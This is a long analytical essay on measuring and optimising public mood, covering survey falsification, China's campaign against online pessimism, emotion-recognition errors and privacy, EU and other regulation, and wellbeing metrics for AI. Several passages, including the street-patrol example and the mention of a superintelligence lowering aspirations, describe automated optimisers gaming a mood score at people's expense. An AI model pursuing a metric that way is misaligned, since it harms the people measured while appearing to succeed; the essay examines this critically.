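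This could make a score change when the government does. Suppose that 70% of a city's residents oppose the national government and understate their happiness by 0.5 points out of 10, while the other 30% support it and overstate theirs by 0.3. The city's average will be 0.26 points too low. If the opposition then wins an election and the two groups swap roles, the average will be 0.06 points too high. The city will appear to have become 0.32 points happier. An adviser unaware of this might attribute the rise to the new government's first policies.

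Frey argues from incentives and offers no data on how many people would act on them. Many respondents would probably not think about politics when a stranger asked how happy they were. The temptation to misreport would be stronger with a device like Stafford Beer's dial, whose users would know that the government was watching the total. It would also be stronger wherever a low score brought money, for a new park for example, because residents would gain by saying they were unhappy.

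The direction of the bias therefore depends on what people expect to happen if they complain. Opponents can exaggerate their unhappiness when complaints are anonymous and safe, but they are more likely to hide it when complaints lead to punishment.

### China's campaign against negative emotions

China is the clearest recent case of a government trying to change the mood its population expresses. On 22 September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a two-month campaign against the "malicious incitement of negative emotions". It was part of a series called Qinglang, or "clear and bright", which began in 2016 with subjects such as fraud and child pornography. An earlier campaign on short videos had already targeted pessimism, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s online censors target short videos, artificial intelligence and ‘pessimism’*.

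The regulator's notice covered social media, short videos and livestreams, including comments, trending topics and recommendations. Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* describes the notice's four categories in detail in English.

| Category | Examples in the notice |
|---|---|
| Stirring up antagonism between groups | Stigmatising people by identity, region or gender; urging fans to attack others; publishing people's private details, or teaching and selling techniques for doing so |
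| Spreading fear and anxiety | Inventing disasters or government announcements; economic rumours presented as inside information; fake experts who use anxiety to sell courses |
| Inciting online violence and hostility | Gory images; videos of animal abuse or self-harm; AI-generated content that glamorises violence |
| Excessively amplifying pessimism | Claims that hard work or education is useless; exaggerating isolated bad cases; memes that encourage people to belittle themselves |

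Many democracies also restrict much of what the first three categories cover. The fourth is different because a person can break the rule by sincerely expressing gloom about their own prospects. The notice told local officials to penalise platforms, accounts and talent agencies for serious violations, and encouraged the public to report offenders. Newsgd's account includes no mood score or numerical target, so the campaign was not an automated optimiser, but it shows that a government that controls the platforms can influence the feelings people express.

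Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* reported that within a week, platforms had removed four influencers, each with tens of millions of followers. One, known as Fangzhang, had bullied other bloggers. Another, Lan Zhanfei, broadcast his travels around the world, which critics saw as showing off his wealth. A third, Hu Chenfeng, divided consumers into "Apple people" who lived well and "Android people" who struggled to get by.

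The fourth, Zhang Xuefeng, gave blunt advice about which university subjects lead to jobs. He lost his accounts on the first day and got them back a month later, on 22 October. In his first broadcast after his return, he said that every subject had great potential and that graduates in any field could find satisfying work (Wang, 2025, *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*). The authorities gave no reason for either decision, and Zhang may have meant what he said. But a sentiment score for his broadcasts would have risen, even though the job market can't have changed that much in a month.

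A few weeks before the campaign, platforms had also begun removing "lying flat" bloggers, who reject the pressure to work hard and get ahead. One of them, Xiao A, filmed himself living in cheap hostels and internet cafés, eating one takeaway meal a day. Global Voices reports that he often looked cheerful. A camera might have scored him as happy, which suggests the censors objected to what he implied about work and ambition, not to his mood. Meanwhile, the main platforms promoted stories that encouraged young people to stay optimistic in badly paid jobs.

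Between 11 and 23 September, Weibo, a platform similar to X, deleted over 100,000 posts and closed more than 1,000 accounts over rumours about the death of an actor, Yu Menglong. These figures are sometimes wrongly cited as a measure of the campaign, which began only near the end of that period. They do show how quickly a platform can remove a subject. People who wanted to keep discussing Yu's death moved to foreign platforms, so a score based on posts on Chinese platforms would no longer include them.

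People can also use irony to get around such rules. David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, joked that the regulator would next have to police extravagant positivity that mocks the leadership. He added that the Communist Party already polices it in other settings. Software that takes such praise literally would count the mockery as positive sentiment.

### The case for the campaign and against it

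The official argument is that some people make money from other people's distress. The New York Times' *China Punishes ‘Excessively Pessimistic’ Social Media Users* reports that China's state broadcaster, CCTV, said tiredness and anxiety are real and deserve respect, but nobody should deliberately amplify them for traffic. Some of the targets fit this description. Chinese journalists had exposed organised groups that taught teenagers how to find and publish a victim's personal details. Zhang Xuefeng sold a card for 17,999 yuan (about $2,500) to parents worried about university admissions, and critics said his warnings about subjects such as mathematics and physics fuelled that worry.

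Independent evidence also suggests that reducing hostility can help. Piccardi and colleagues found that moving hostile political posts down people's feeds on X made them less angry and sad, at least while they were reading. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), a comparative study, suggests that laws against cyberbullying may even make women more willing to share things online. These findings support action against threats and harassment, but they offer little support for discouraging ordinary complaints, such as a graduate's post that her degree was a waste of time.

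Critics object first to the vagueness of the rules. Wang writes that platforms took the safest approach and throttled or deleted posts indiscriminately. Bandurski argues that such campaigns are meant to create fear, because editors and platforms that don't know where the limits are will stay well inside them. CCTV's commentary cited the comment "stay single and childless for peace of mind" as an example of extreme antagonism, though someone might write that after a bad divorce without wanting to incite anyone.

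The deeper objection is that much of the pessimism has a cause. Youth unemployment reached 18.9% in August 2025, the highest since China changed its method of calculating the figure in 2023. Wang argues that three of the four categories correspond to problems young people often discuss: conflict between men and women, unemployment and social pressure. By blaming malicious agitators for these complaints, the government can treat the complaints as a threat to national security instead of answering them. Wang writes for a think tank that is critical of the Chinese government, and has to infer the reasons for particular bans. But the notice itself confirms that messages like "education is useless" were forbidden at a time of high youth unemployment.

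The approach continued after the two months ended. On 28 November 2025, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo that the country needed better long-term mechanisms for governing the internet, according to CSIS's *At the 23rd collective study session of the CCP Politburo*.

### Did anyone feel better?

No published data show that the campaign changed how people in China feel. The reports count bans and deletions, describe what disappeared and quote experts. NTU's *In China, expressing overly negative emotions on social media* (2025) says the platforms had made their part of the internet a happier place, but that describes only the posts.

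Simon Luo, a social scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, warned that the campaign could deepen young people's pessimism because it left the economic causes in place. A mental health expert told the BBC, in an interview that Business Standard cited, that people who vent online have not necessarily given up on work or society, and that losing this outlet might make their mental health worse. Nobody has tested either prediction on this campaign.

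In a 1997 experiment, the psychologists James Gross and Robert Levenson had 180 women watch short films, and asked half of them to hide their reactions. Hiding a reaction to a sad film did not make the women less sad, but hiding a reaction to a funny one made them less amused. So people who hide all their reactions may lose some of the pleasure and keep the sadness. Workers who talked to researchers about emotion recognition said that changing or displaying feelings for the software took a toll on them, and that trying to make it read them favourably made them anxious and distracted them from their work, according to the University of Michigan.

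But being unable to post about a feeling is different from hiding it for the length of a film. Someone who can't complain on Weibo may still complain to a friend over dinner, and could even feel better for it. People who stop seeing gloomy posts may also feel better, as the experiments on X suggest. A campaign could therefore harm the people who used to post and help some of those who used to read, so average mood could rise or fall.

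Measuring this would take a survey that people believe is safe to answer. The list experiment is one technique for detecting preference falsification. Researchers give one group four harmless statements and ask how many are true, but not which. A second group gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I feel hopeless about my future". If the first group's average is 1.8 and the second's is 2.1, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has admitted to it.

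The protection makes the estimate less precise. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 1,000 people, the typical error in the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.045. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%. Researchers would need far larger groups, before and after a campaign, to detect a change of a few percentage points. Even then, a frightened person might not trust the method, given that the promise of encryption made no difference in Kazakhstan.

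### What rulers stop hearing

A government that discourages complaints also loses information it needs. Karpa describes an "information dilemma" for authoritarian rulers. Because they censor the press and manipulate elections, they don't know what their citizens really think, so they can't tell which opponents to win over and which to repress. They monitor social media partly to recover this information, since posts can reveal protests early and expose bad local officials. But the monitoring works only while people keep posting what they think, and punishing gloomy posts discourages them from doing so.

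Kuran's theory explains how badly this can go wrong. In a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he discussed how it explains why revolutions take everyone by surprise. Suppose that ten people all want their mayor to resign, but none will protest alone. Two of them would join if they saw one other person protesting. A third would need to see two, a fourth three, and so on up to the tenth, who would need to see nine. All ten praise the mayor in public, so the town's mood score is perfect.

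Then the price of bread goes up, and one of the first two becomes angry enough to protest alone. The other joins, which is enough for the third, and soon all ten are in the street. Only one person's willingness to act had changed, and the mayor's mood score did not predict the protest because it measured what people were prepared to say while everyone else was silent. In another town with the same score, where the first two people each needed to see two others protesting, the same price rise would have produced only one protester.

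Most lost warnings are about smaller problems than a revolution. A post that says a degree is useless may be a sign that universities are training people for jobs that don't exist, and an education ministry could use a hundred thousand such posts to work out which subjects and cities to look at. Unemployment statistics contain some of the same information, but they arrive later and don't show why people have stopped looking for work. An official who sees only cheerful posts might not learn of the problem until the graduates have moved away.

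An automated system would lose the same information without anyone choosing to ignore it. If software raises its score by making unhappy people harder to hear, each increase leaves it with less data about what is wrong. The engineers could keep a separate channel for complaints and reward nobody for emptying it. People would use that channel only if they believed that complaining would not harm them.

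## What follows if emotion recognition fails, and what if it works?

Critics of emotion recognition complain both that it misreads what people feel and that it exposes what they feel. Both complaints can be right, since software may misread one person and expose the next. But a more accurate sensor would reduce the misreading and make the exposure worse.

### When the readings are wrong

Random errors mostly waste money, because a city that relies on noisy readings will sometimes keep a useless set of lamps and scrap a good one. Consistent errors do more damage, because an optimiser can exploit them.

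Suppose 1,000 people visit a street, each with a mood of 6 out of 10. A camera reads 800 of them correctly but reads the other 200 as 4, because it mistakes their ordinary expressions for anger. (Face++ showed a bias of this kind against Black basketball players.) The average reading is 5.6. Better lighting would improve everyone's mood by 0.1 and raise the score to 5.7. Police patrols that stop people the camera labels angry would worsen everyone's mood by 0.1, but would also drive away three-quarters of the people it misreads. The score would then cover 850 people:

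(800 × 5.9 + 50 × 3.9) / 850 = 5.78.

An optimiser would choose the patrols. Everyone still on the street would be slightly less happy, and 150 people would have lost their night out, even though nobody had told the optimiser to treat any group differently.

SPOT, a programme introduced at American airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001, went wrong in a similar way without any optimiser. It cost about $900 million and used a checklist of 94 signs of stress, fear or deception to pick out passengers for questioning. People from groups with reason to be nervous around the police showed more of these signs, so critics came to see the programme as racial profiling. Some of the readings may have been correct, but a stressed passenger was not necessarily dangerous. Being singled out also gave people another reason to be nervous the next time they flew.

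People have no good way to dispute a feeling that a machine assigns to them. Aeon supermarkets in Japan use a system called Mr Smile to rate the length and sincerity of employees' smiles. Someone who gets the wrong tax bill can produce receipts, but a cashier whose smile the system rates as insincere has only her own word as evidence. Visitors to a street with a mood camera are even worse off. They have nothing to appeal against, because they never see their own readings and a decision to send more patrols is not about any one of them.

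### When the readings are right

In her dissertation *Emotional privacy* (2026), Alexandra Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, imagines software that reads everyone's feelings correctly, in every culture and in real time. No such system exists, but she wants to find objections to emotion recognition that would still apply if one did.

In one of her scenarios, a surgeon called Marie comes to work after a bad morning in a custody dispute. She is known for her composure and looking forward to operating. The hospital's monitor announces in front of her colleagues that she is "Not emotionally ready to proceed". It suspends her authority to sign orders, and she has to attend a talk about her wellbeing. In another scenario, a minister apologises on television after someone stabs a teenager to death, and viewers' phones show "remorse (10%)". Commentators then discuss the score instead of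 what she said. In a third, a man called Alfred wears a stress tracker at dinner. When a friend's spouse speaks, his phone reports an "arousal spike (87%)", and two other guests see it.

Every reading is correct, but all three people lose what Prégent calls *expressive discretion*, the ability to manage how easily others can read their feelings. She argues that people have a moral right to emotional privacy, and that a technology violates this right when it defeats that ability. A blush or an unusually perceptive friend doesn't violate the right, because the person can still manage most of what others see. Other interests can outweigh the right, but whoever overrides it has to give reasons and keep the intrusion proportionate.

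Discretion matters partly because people often express an attitude before they fully feel it. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, gives the example of someone who has decided to get over their irritation and apologises while still feeling it. Today the other person can accept the apology and see how things go. If a device reports the irritation, the apology looks false, and the two may never make up. A nurse who hides her worry to calm a patient would have the same difficulty if a device reported it.

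People might adapt to this, as they have to other losses of privacy. Prégent replies that if people judged forgiveness by detected feelings, it would no longer be the same practice, because nobody could commit to forgiving before they felt forgiving. This argument is convincing for apologies and forgiveness, but less so for everyday politeness. Most customers already know that a cashier's smile may not be heartfelt, and if everyone's minor irritations were visible all day, people might soon stop caring about them.

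Transparency could also protect people from those who hide hostility behind good manners. Prégent accepts this, and thinks closer scrutiny may be justified in a few high-stakes settings that already have their own rules and accountability. She objects to extending it to ordinary life, where concealment also lets people be tactful and patient.

### Is a machine just a better observer?

A harder objection comes from the philosopher Jesper Ryberg's work on surveillance cameras. He argued that if a neighbour does nothing wrong by watching the street from her window, critics of cameras have to show that a camera differs in a relevant way. Similarly, we read each other's faces all the time, so perhaps emotion recognition only does the same thing better.

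Prégent answers that small improvements can add up to a different kind of thing. Mobile phones improved step by step until they were pocket computers, with calls as a minor feature. When a human observer guesses what someone feels, that person can correct the guess, or the observer can tactfully ignore it. The software she imagines would read everyone's emotions continuously, and people could do little about it.

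Her answer identifies a real difference, but does not show how accurate or widespread a system must be before that difference matters. She assumes a flawless system has already passed the threshold. She also says the damage begins as soon as reliable readings become continuously available, which does not fit easily with an argument about gradual accumulation. Neither claim would be much help to a legislator dealing with a system that is right 80% of the time.

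An older reply to Ryberg, by the philosopher Annabelle Lever, applies better to mood-sensing loops. She pointed out that a state, unlike a neighbour, can coerce people and owes them a justification for what it does. A neighbour who notices that the street looks tense can't send a patrol. A platform can't arrest anyone, but unlike a friend who sees that you are sad, it can change what everybody else reads.

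Marie's case also involves a mistake that better sensors would not fix. The monitor correctly detects that she is upset, but that does not show she will operate badly, and her record might be a better guide to that. If distress did make surgeons more dangerous, her patients would have a strong interest in knowing about it. The SPOT programme made the same mistake when it inferred what people were likely to do from what they felt.

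### Accurate readings of a whole population

Prégent's scenarios concern individuals. A population average need not expose any one person's feelings, but it could still weaken people as a group. Rulers who punish complaints don't know what their citizens think, which gives the citizens some protection. A sensor that measured feelings accurately, whatever people chose to say, would remove that protection.

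In the town where ten residents praise the mayor in public but all want the mayor to resign, an accurate average would show the mayor that the praise was false. The mayor could then deal with the cause of their unhappiness, or have the police watch for the first sign of a protest. If everyone could see the reading, as Stafford Beer wanted, the residents would find out that most of their neighbours were unhappy too, and might all protest the same day. Who can see the readings therefore matters more as the sensor gets more accurate. Prégent calls total transparency "a latent form of social control" in one of the propositions published with the dissertation, which fits the case where only the mayor can see the readings.

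Accuracy also makes it easier to steer people's moods. Suppose a platform wants to find out whether a kind of post cheers up one user by 0.1 points. If each reading has a random error of 2 points, the platform needs about 1,600 readings to reduce the typical error of the average to 0.05. At one reading a day, that would take more than four years. If the random error is only 0.2 points, 16 readings are enough, which would take just over two weeks. Moods also vary for unrelated reasons, which would lengthen both times and narrow the gap. A poor sensor limits an operator to learning what works on average for a crowd, while a good one could let it run a separate loop for each person.

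### Would better accuracy answer the objections?

Improved accuracy affects each objection to emotion recognition differently. Some companies that sell the technology argue that it will make people more honest and open about their feelings. They tend to treat its remaining errors as a technical problem that better data will solve.

| Objection | Effect of a more accurate sensor |
|---|---|
| The software misreads some groups more than others | Shrinks, if accuracy improves for those groups too |
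| People can't dispute their readings | Fewer readings are wrong, but people who get a wrong one are less likely to be believed |
| A feeling is weak evidence that someone is dangerous or unfit for work | No change |
| The software reveals what people chose to keep private | Gets worse |
| Operators can use it to steer people's moods | Gets worse |
| The score rises when unhappy people leave | No change |

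Only the first objection could disappear altogether. Accuracy also has a drawback, because developers often pursue it by adding more sensors, such as a microphone and a heart-rate monitor alongside a camera. A system that misreads faces may become more accurate by also reading people's pulses, which they can't control.

Prégent concludes that regulators should ask whether a use of the technology damages what emotional expressions do for people, not just whether its readings are correct. She would restrict real-time readings in personal and professional dealings, and keep them out of performance reviews, disciplinary cases and judgements of sincerity. Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) reports that she also thinks the technology could help doctors detect neurological disorders early and help some people recognise emotions.

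Her test gives clear results for a hospital or an office, where people depend on one another, reassure one another and apologise. It is less helpful for a street camera that keeps only an average, because the camera doesn't make anyone's apology fail. The objections to that camera concern who leaves the street and who controls the readings.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), was the first major law to define and regulate emotion recognition. It defines emotion recognition systems as AI systems meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data (personal data about their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics). The Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. They note that emotional expression varies across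 cultures and situations, and even within one person.

The Act's rules take effect in stages. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed some of them but did not withdraw the bans already in force.

| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | No subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
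| Ban in workplaces and education | No inferring of emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency | Operators must tell people that emotion recognition is being used on them, with an exception for some crime-fighting uses | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties | Risk management, good-quality data, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

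The high-risk duties apply to emotion recognition that the Act allows. According to the amending law, these duties were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The new date covers the stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists biometrics among the fields affected.

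The delay may last longer for products already on sale. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a mood camera before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would fix flaws.

In the EU, the workplace ban would cover much of what American workers described to researchers at the University of Michigan, but it has gaps. Marie's hospital could argue that its monitor protects patients and so falls under the safety exception. Detecting physical states such as pain or tiredness does not count as emotion recognition. Detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown or a raised voice, counts only if the software uses it to infer an emotion. Andrew McStay, who studies emotion-reading AI, points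 out that a call-centre manager could therefore arguably discipline an employee because software says they *sound* grumpy, so long as it doesn't infer that they *are* grumpy.

Prégent argues that rules like these give no principled reason to limit systems that work. If lawmakers banned emotion recognition because it was unreliable, companies could ask them to lift the ban once the technology became reliable. The criticism is fair for much of the Act but slightly overstated. The recital that questions the science also calls these systems intrusive and mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education. A perfectly accurate system would give an employer even more power over its staff, so that part of the reasoning would still apply.

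### Streets and police stations under the Act

The workplace and education ban does not cover visitors to a public street. If the Stratumseind lab in Eindhoven were running its voice-stress software today, it would probably have to tell visitors about it. From December 2027, similar new systems would normally have to meet the high-risk duties as well. A provider can avoid these duties by documenting that its system poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles individuals.

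A system that measures the atmosphere without analysing anyone's body is harder to classify. Software that infers tension from a street's total noise level would probably fall outside the definition, because noise level is hardly biometric data about a person. But it could still trigger the same patrols or lighting changes.

The Act has no general ban on police use of emotion recognition. In an article summarised by PYMNTS, a business news site, the legal scholar Georgios Bouchagiar argues that the Act gives less protection than the European Parliament originally wanted. He is particularly concerned about police software said to detect feelings that people are not yet aware of. A suspect would struggle to deny such a reading convincingly, even if it were wrong.

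### Scoring what people write

Most population-wide mood measures that researchers have tested use text. The words of a post are not a bodily characteristic, so scoring them for mood largely falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition. The Act's ban prohibits an employer from inferring anger from a worker's voice in a meeting, but not from the same worker's emails. The Act might also cover software that infers anger from how fast someone types, since typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic.

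This distinction makes less sense for a mood optimiser than it did when the main worry was the science of facial expressions, because platforms have far more text from their users than video of their faces, and they control who sees that text.

The ban on manipulation doesn't depend on biometric data, so it can apply to feeds and chatbots. But an operator breaks it only by using a manipulative or deceptive technique that seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to make one that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Facebook's 2012 experiment would probably not break the ban, since its measured effect was tiny. A chatbot that encourages suggestible users to take drugs comes much closer to breaking it, and a violation doesn't require the developer to have intended the harm.

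A feed that hides gloomy posts lies somewhere in between. It may have little effect on any one reader while depriving thousands of unhappy people of an audience. The recitals cover harm to groups and harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could try to use the ban against the feed. But the regulator would also have to show that the feed had distorted particular decisions, which is difficult when the main effect is that people feel ignored.

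### Data protection and platform law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, fills part of the gap. Scoring an identifiable person's posts is processing personal data, even if the operator keeps only the average afterwards. The operator needs a legal basis for the scoring and has to tell people about it. People can ask to see their data and have errors corrected, but the GDPR doesn't specify how someone could prove that a mood score of −0.6 is wrong.

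The GDPR, adopted in 2016, includes health and political opinions in its list of specially protected data, so a score that suggests depression or hostility to the government may qualify. The list does not include feelings, and the word "emotion" does not appear in the regulation, but *Affective Computing and Emotional Data* (Fabiano, 2025) discusses why emotional data more generally may count as sensitive. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

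National regulators can also apply pressure. The Dutch Data Protection Authority has called emotion recognition "dubious and risky" and urged strict regulation, MLex reports in *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns*.

The EU's Digital Services Act places further duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X. They must explain the main factors that determine what users see, and offer a feed that is not based on profiling. They must also assess and reduce certain risks from their services, including serious harm to people's mental wellbeing. If X made mood a main factor in its ranking, it would have to tell its users, and regulators could ask how the change was affecting those users.

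In the town of 1,000 people, the unhappy residents could use the right to switch off their own personalised feeds, but their posts would stay hidden from neighbours who left theirs on.

The European Union's 2026 amendments give the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for applying the AI Act to AI that the largest platforms build into their own services. One office may be better able to investigate a company like X than 27 national authorities, but few of the duties it can enforce under the Act apply to scoring text.

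### The United States, China and Britain

The United States regulates emotion recognition mainly through general consumer and privacy laws and state laws on particular uses. Since 2020, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act has required employers who use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and get their consent. A 2025 Illinois law on therapy forbids licensed professionals to let AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. By contrast, the EU's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace exempts medical uses.

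Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on data protection law. In 2022 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations to assess the public risks of emotion analysis before using it. The regulator said underdeveloped algorithms could lead to bias and discrimination, and that it would investigate organisations that acted irresponsibly. Like the EU's recitals, this warning is based mostly on the technology's failures.

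China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, allows cameras to collect images of people in public places only if public security requires it and clear signs are posted. Operators may not use the images for other purposes without each person's separate consent. As written, the law would rule out a camera that measured shoppers' moods to increase sales. But public security is a broad category, and a government that has campaigned against online pessimism might decide that it includes monitoring the public's mood.

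In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. The rules would ban providers from manipulating users through "emotional traps". They would also require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they find extreme emotions or addiction. Illinois, by contrast, forbids therapists to use AI to detect a client's distress. A company must notice a suicidal user's distress before it can respond, but a system that detects distress could also be used to detect discontent.

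## Could wellbeing be a safe target?

Wellbeing is a better goal than positive sentiment, and surveys measure it well enough to be useful. But people can game a survey too, and even honest answers leave out some things that matter to the people giving them. Using surveys to check a few limited changes is much safer than letting software search for whatever raises the scores.

### The case for happiness as the goal

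The laws on emotion recognition restrict how operators measure feelings, but they don't set a goal for governments. The British economist Richard Layard thinks that goal should be happiness. He argues in his 2005 book, which Frey and Stutzer (2010) quote in *Happiness and public choice*, that a government can't work out how to treat criminals or solve traffic problems from appeals to freedom or kindness, so it needs an overarching goal. *Wellbeing as the Goal of Policy* (2021) gives a rule for pursuing that goal, which is to spend a fixed budget where it buys the most wellbeing per pound.

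In *A Happy Choice*, Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019) propose a unit of wellbeing called the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction (on the usual scale from 0 to 10) for one person for one year. Suppose a council is choosing between counselling and a new road. The counselling costs £500,000 and raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.5 for a year, which produces 500 WELLBYs at £1,000 each. The road costs £2 million and raises the satisfaction of 10,000 people by 0.05 for a year. This also produces 500 WELLBYs, but at £4,000 each, so the council should pay for the counselling first.

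The WELLBY is modelled on a similar unit that health services use to compare treatments. Officials adopted that unit when it was still crude and improved it over decades of use.

There is good evidence that people's answers to questions about their wellbeing are meaningful. Frijters and colleagues report that friends and relatives give similar ratings of a person's happiness, that workers with low job satisfaction are more likely to quit, and that less satisfied married people are more likely to separate. Only about 1% of people skip the question in large British and German surveys. The economist Jan-Emmanuel De Neve calls three decades of research on the validity of such measures "pretty convincing" in the Financial Times' *Discord over use of happiness metrics to steer policy* (2024).

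Targeting life satisfaction might also change what governments spend money on. In a British survey, researchers could explain only 19% of the differences in people's life satisfaction. Income accounted for about a tenth of that 19%, while physical and mental health and having a partner or a job accounted for much of the rest. These are correlations, so some people may be single or out of work partly because they were unhappy.

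Frijters and colleagues admit that people can lie about their satisfaction, that questionnaire design can change the answers, and that researchers need large samples to detect small effects. Most of the evidence comes from people who had nothing to gain by giving a particular answer. It therefore shows that life satisfaction is a good measure, but not that it would remain one if budgets depended on it.

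### Should citizens be more than "metric stations"?

The economists Frey and Stutzer accept that surveys measure individual welfare fairly well, but they oppose maximising the total, partly because governments and citizens would manipulate it. Their deeper objection is that maximising it reduces citizens to "metric stations", who report how they feel while officials decide what to do. People also care about how a government makes its decisions, and they benefit from having a say. Frey and Stutzer call this benefit *procedural utility*.

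*Happiness and Public Policy* (Stutzer, 2019) describes an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. Some villages, chosen at random, picked a development project by direct vote, while representatives decided in the others. Both methods led to similar projects, but the villagers who voted were much more satisfied with the choice and more likely to think it fair.

Under a government that maximises happiness, the right to vote depends on survey results. A utilitarian can reply that if voting makes people happier, such a government will let them vote. But it would have to abolish the vote if people turned out to be slightly happier when experts decided.

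Frey and Stutzer want citizens to agree on the basic rules and use happiness research in their debates. Researchers could study whether people are happier where they can vote on taxes, for example, but they would not calculate the happiest tax rate for a government to impose. Layard could fairly object that this approach doesn't tell voters how to choose between a clinic and a road. WELLBY figures could help them choose, and Frey and Stutzer would welcome that. The two sides disagree only when the figures favour the clinic and the voters want the road.

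Frey and Stutzer also cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method can combine everyone's rankings into a consistent ranking for society while meeting a few reasonable conditions. This objection is weaker, because Arrow's proof assumes we know only how each person ranks the options. Adding up survey scores also uses how satisfied people are, and assumes that one person's 7 is comparable to another's. Frey and Stutzer think such comparisons may cause fewer problems in practice than in theory.

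### The experience machine and adaptation

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank, believing they were real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. If he was right, a system could make everyone feel wonderful, measure their feelings perfectly and still give them bad lives. Asking about life satisfaction would not reveal the problem, because a person in the tank could honestly rate their life 10 out of 10.

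Some hedonists reply that people refuse mainly because they prefer what they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along, many chose to stay. Utilitarians who value satisfied desires have an easier reply. If someone wants real friends, the machine doesn't give them what they want, however they feel.

Frijters and colleagues describe a study of everyday choices, such as one between more sleep and more income. In all but one of 17 scenarios, at most a quarter of people rejected the option they thought would make them happier. Happiness therefore seems to be most of what people want in such choices, which supports using it to decide between building a clinic and building a road. The study gives less reason to trust a powerful optimiser with the same target, because it might sacrifice everything else people want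 for a little more happiness.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with poverty or oppression for years often learn to want less and to take pleasure in small mercies. Suppose a woman whose family kept her out of school rates her life 7 out of 10, while a well-paid man who has just missed a promotion rates his 5. A government that helped the least satisfied people would help him first.

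Layard's rule avoids this mistake because it directs money to where it produces the largest gain, not to the people with the lowest scores. But schooling might raise the woman's expectations as well as her prospects, so her score might hardly change. Stutzer notes that two studies of the same British reform, which added a year of compulsory schooling, found opposite effects on life satisfaction.

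Utilitarians can also point out that people don't adapt to everything. People in richer countries report higher life satisfaction on average, and unemployed people report lower satisfaction than people with jobs. Surveys therefore detect deprivation, though they may understate it. Sen himself co-wrote a 2009 report that, according to Frijters and colleagues, singled out life satisfaction as the most useful measure for anyone who wanted a single summary.

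Adaptation becomes more dangerous when someone can cause it deliberately. Frey and Stutzer imagine a government that lowers people's material aspirations so that they appreciate later benefits more. Bill Hibbard came to fear that a superintelligent machine would do something similar.

### Proposals for AI

In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed judging AI by its effects on wellbeing. In *Rethinking EU AI policy*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) argue that the European public is in effect a shareholder in AI companies, because it supports them with tax breaks, funding, land, water and electricity. Wachter also counts weaker privacy, labour and environmental laws as a subsidy in *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*, published in Computer Weekly. In *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies*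 (2026), the group proposes requiring companies that want subsidies to predict measurable benefits for happiness, and holding them to those predictions.

The proposal focuses on three well-studied sources of happiness: close relationships, competence, and autonomy (acting for reasons you endorse). Competence would probably be the easiest to check. If a company claims that its tutoring software makes students more capable, an examiner can test the students without the software. Autonomy is harder to check, because people might report feeling free even when a persuasive chatbot has shaped what they want.

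The proposal would not let software pursue happiness by itself, which makes it much safer than a mood optimiser. But it would pay companies for good results, so they would have reasons to make modest predictions and choose favourable measures. An independent body would need to set the measures and compare the product's users with similar people who don't use it.

Facebook has already tried something similar. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) describes how the company began promoting "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, citing research that linked them to wellbeing. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of users which content they found meaningful, trained a model to predict such interactions, and added the predictions to its ranking. It also estimated that changes to its video recommendations and other features had cut the time people spent on the site by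 about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, which suggests it was willing to give up some engagement.

Facebook's system didn't observe whether anyone's wellbeing improved because, as Stray points out, those effects happen outside people's use of the site. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook's own researchers had warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage. X's feed had the same problem when it favoured replies.

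Stray still thinks platforms should use wellbeing measures to judge their managers, direct their algorithms, or both, as long as they involve the affected community and keep checking the results. One of his examples shows why the checks have to continue for months. When YouTube stopped recommending lurid tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks. After three months it was higher than before the change, according to a YouTube executive.

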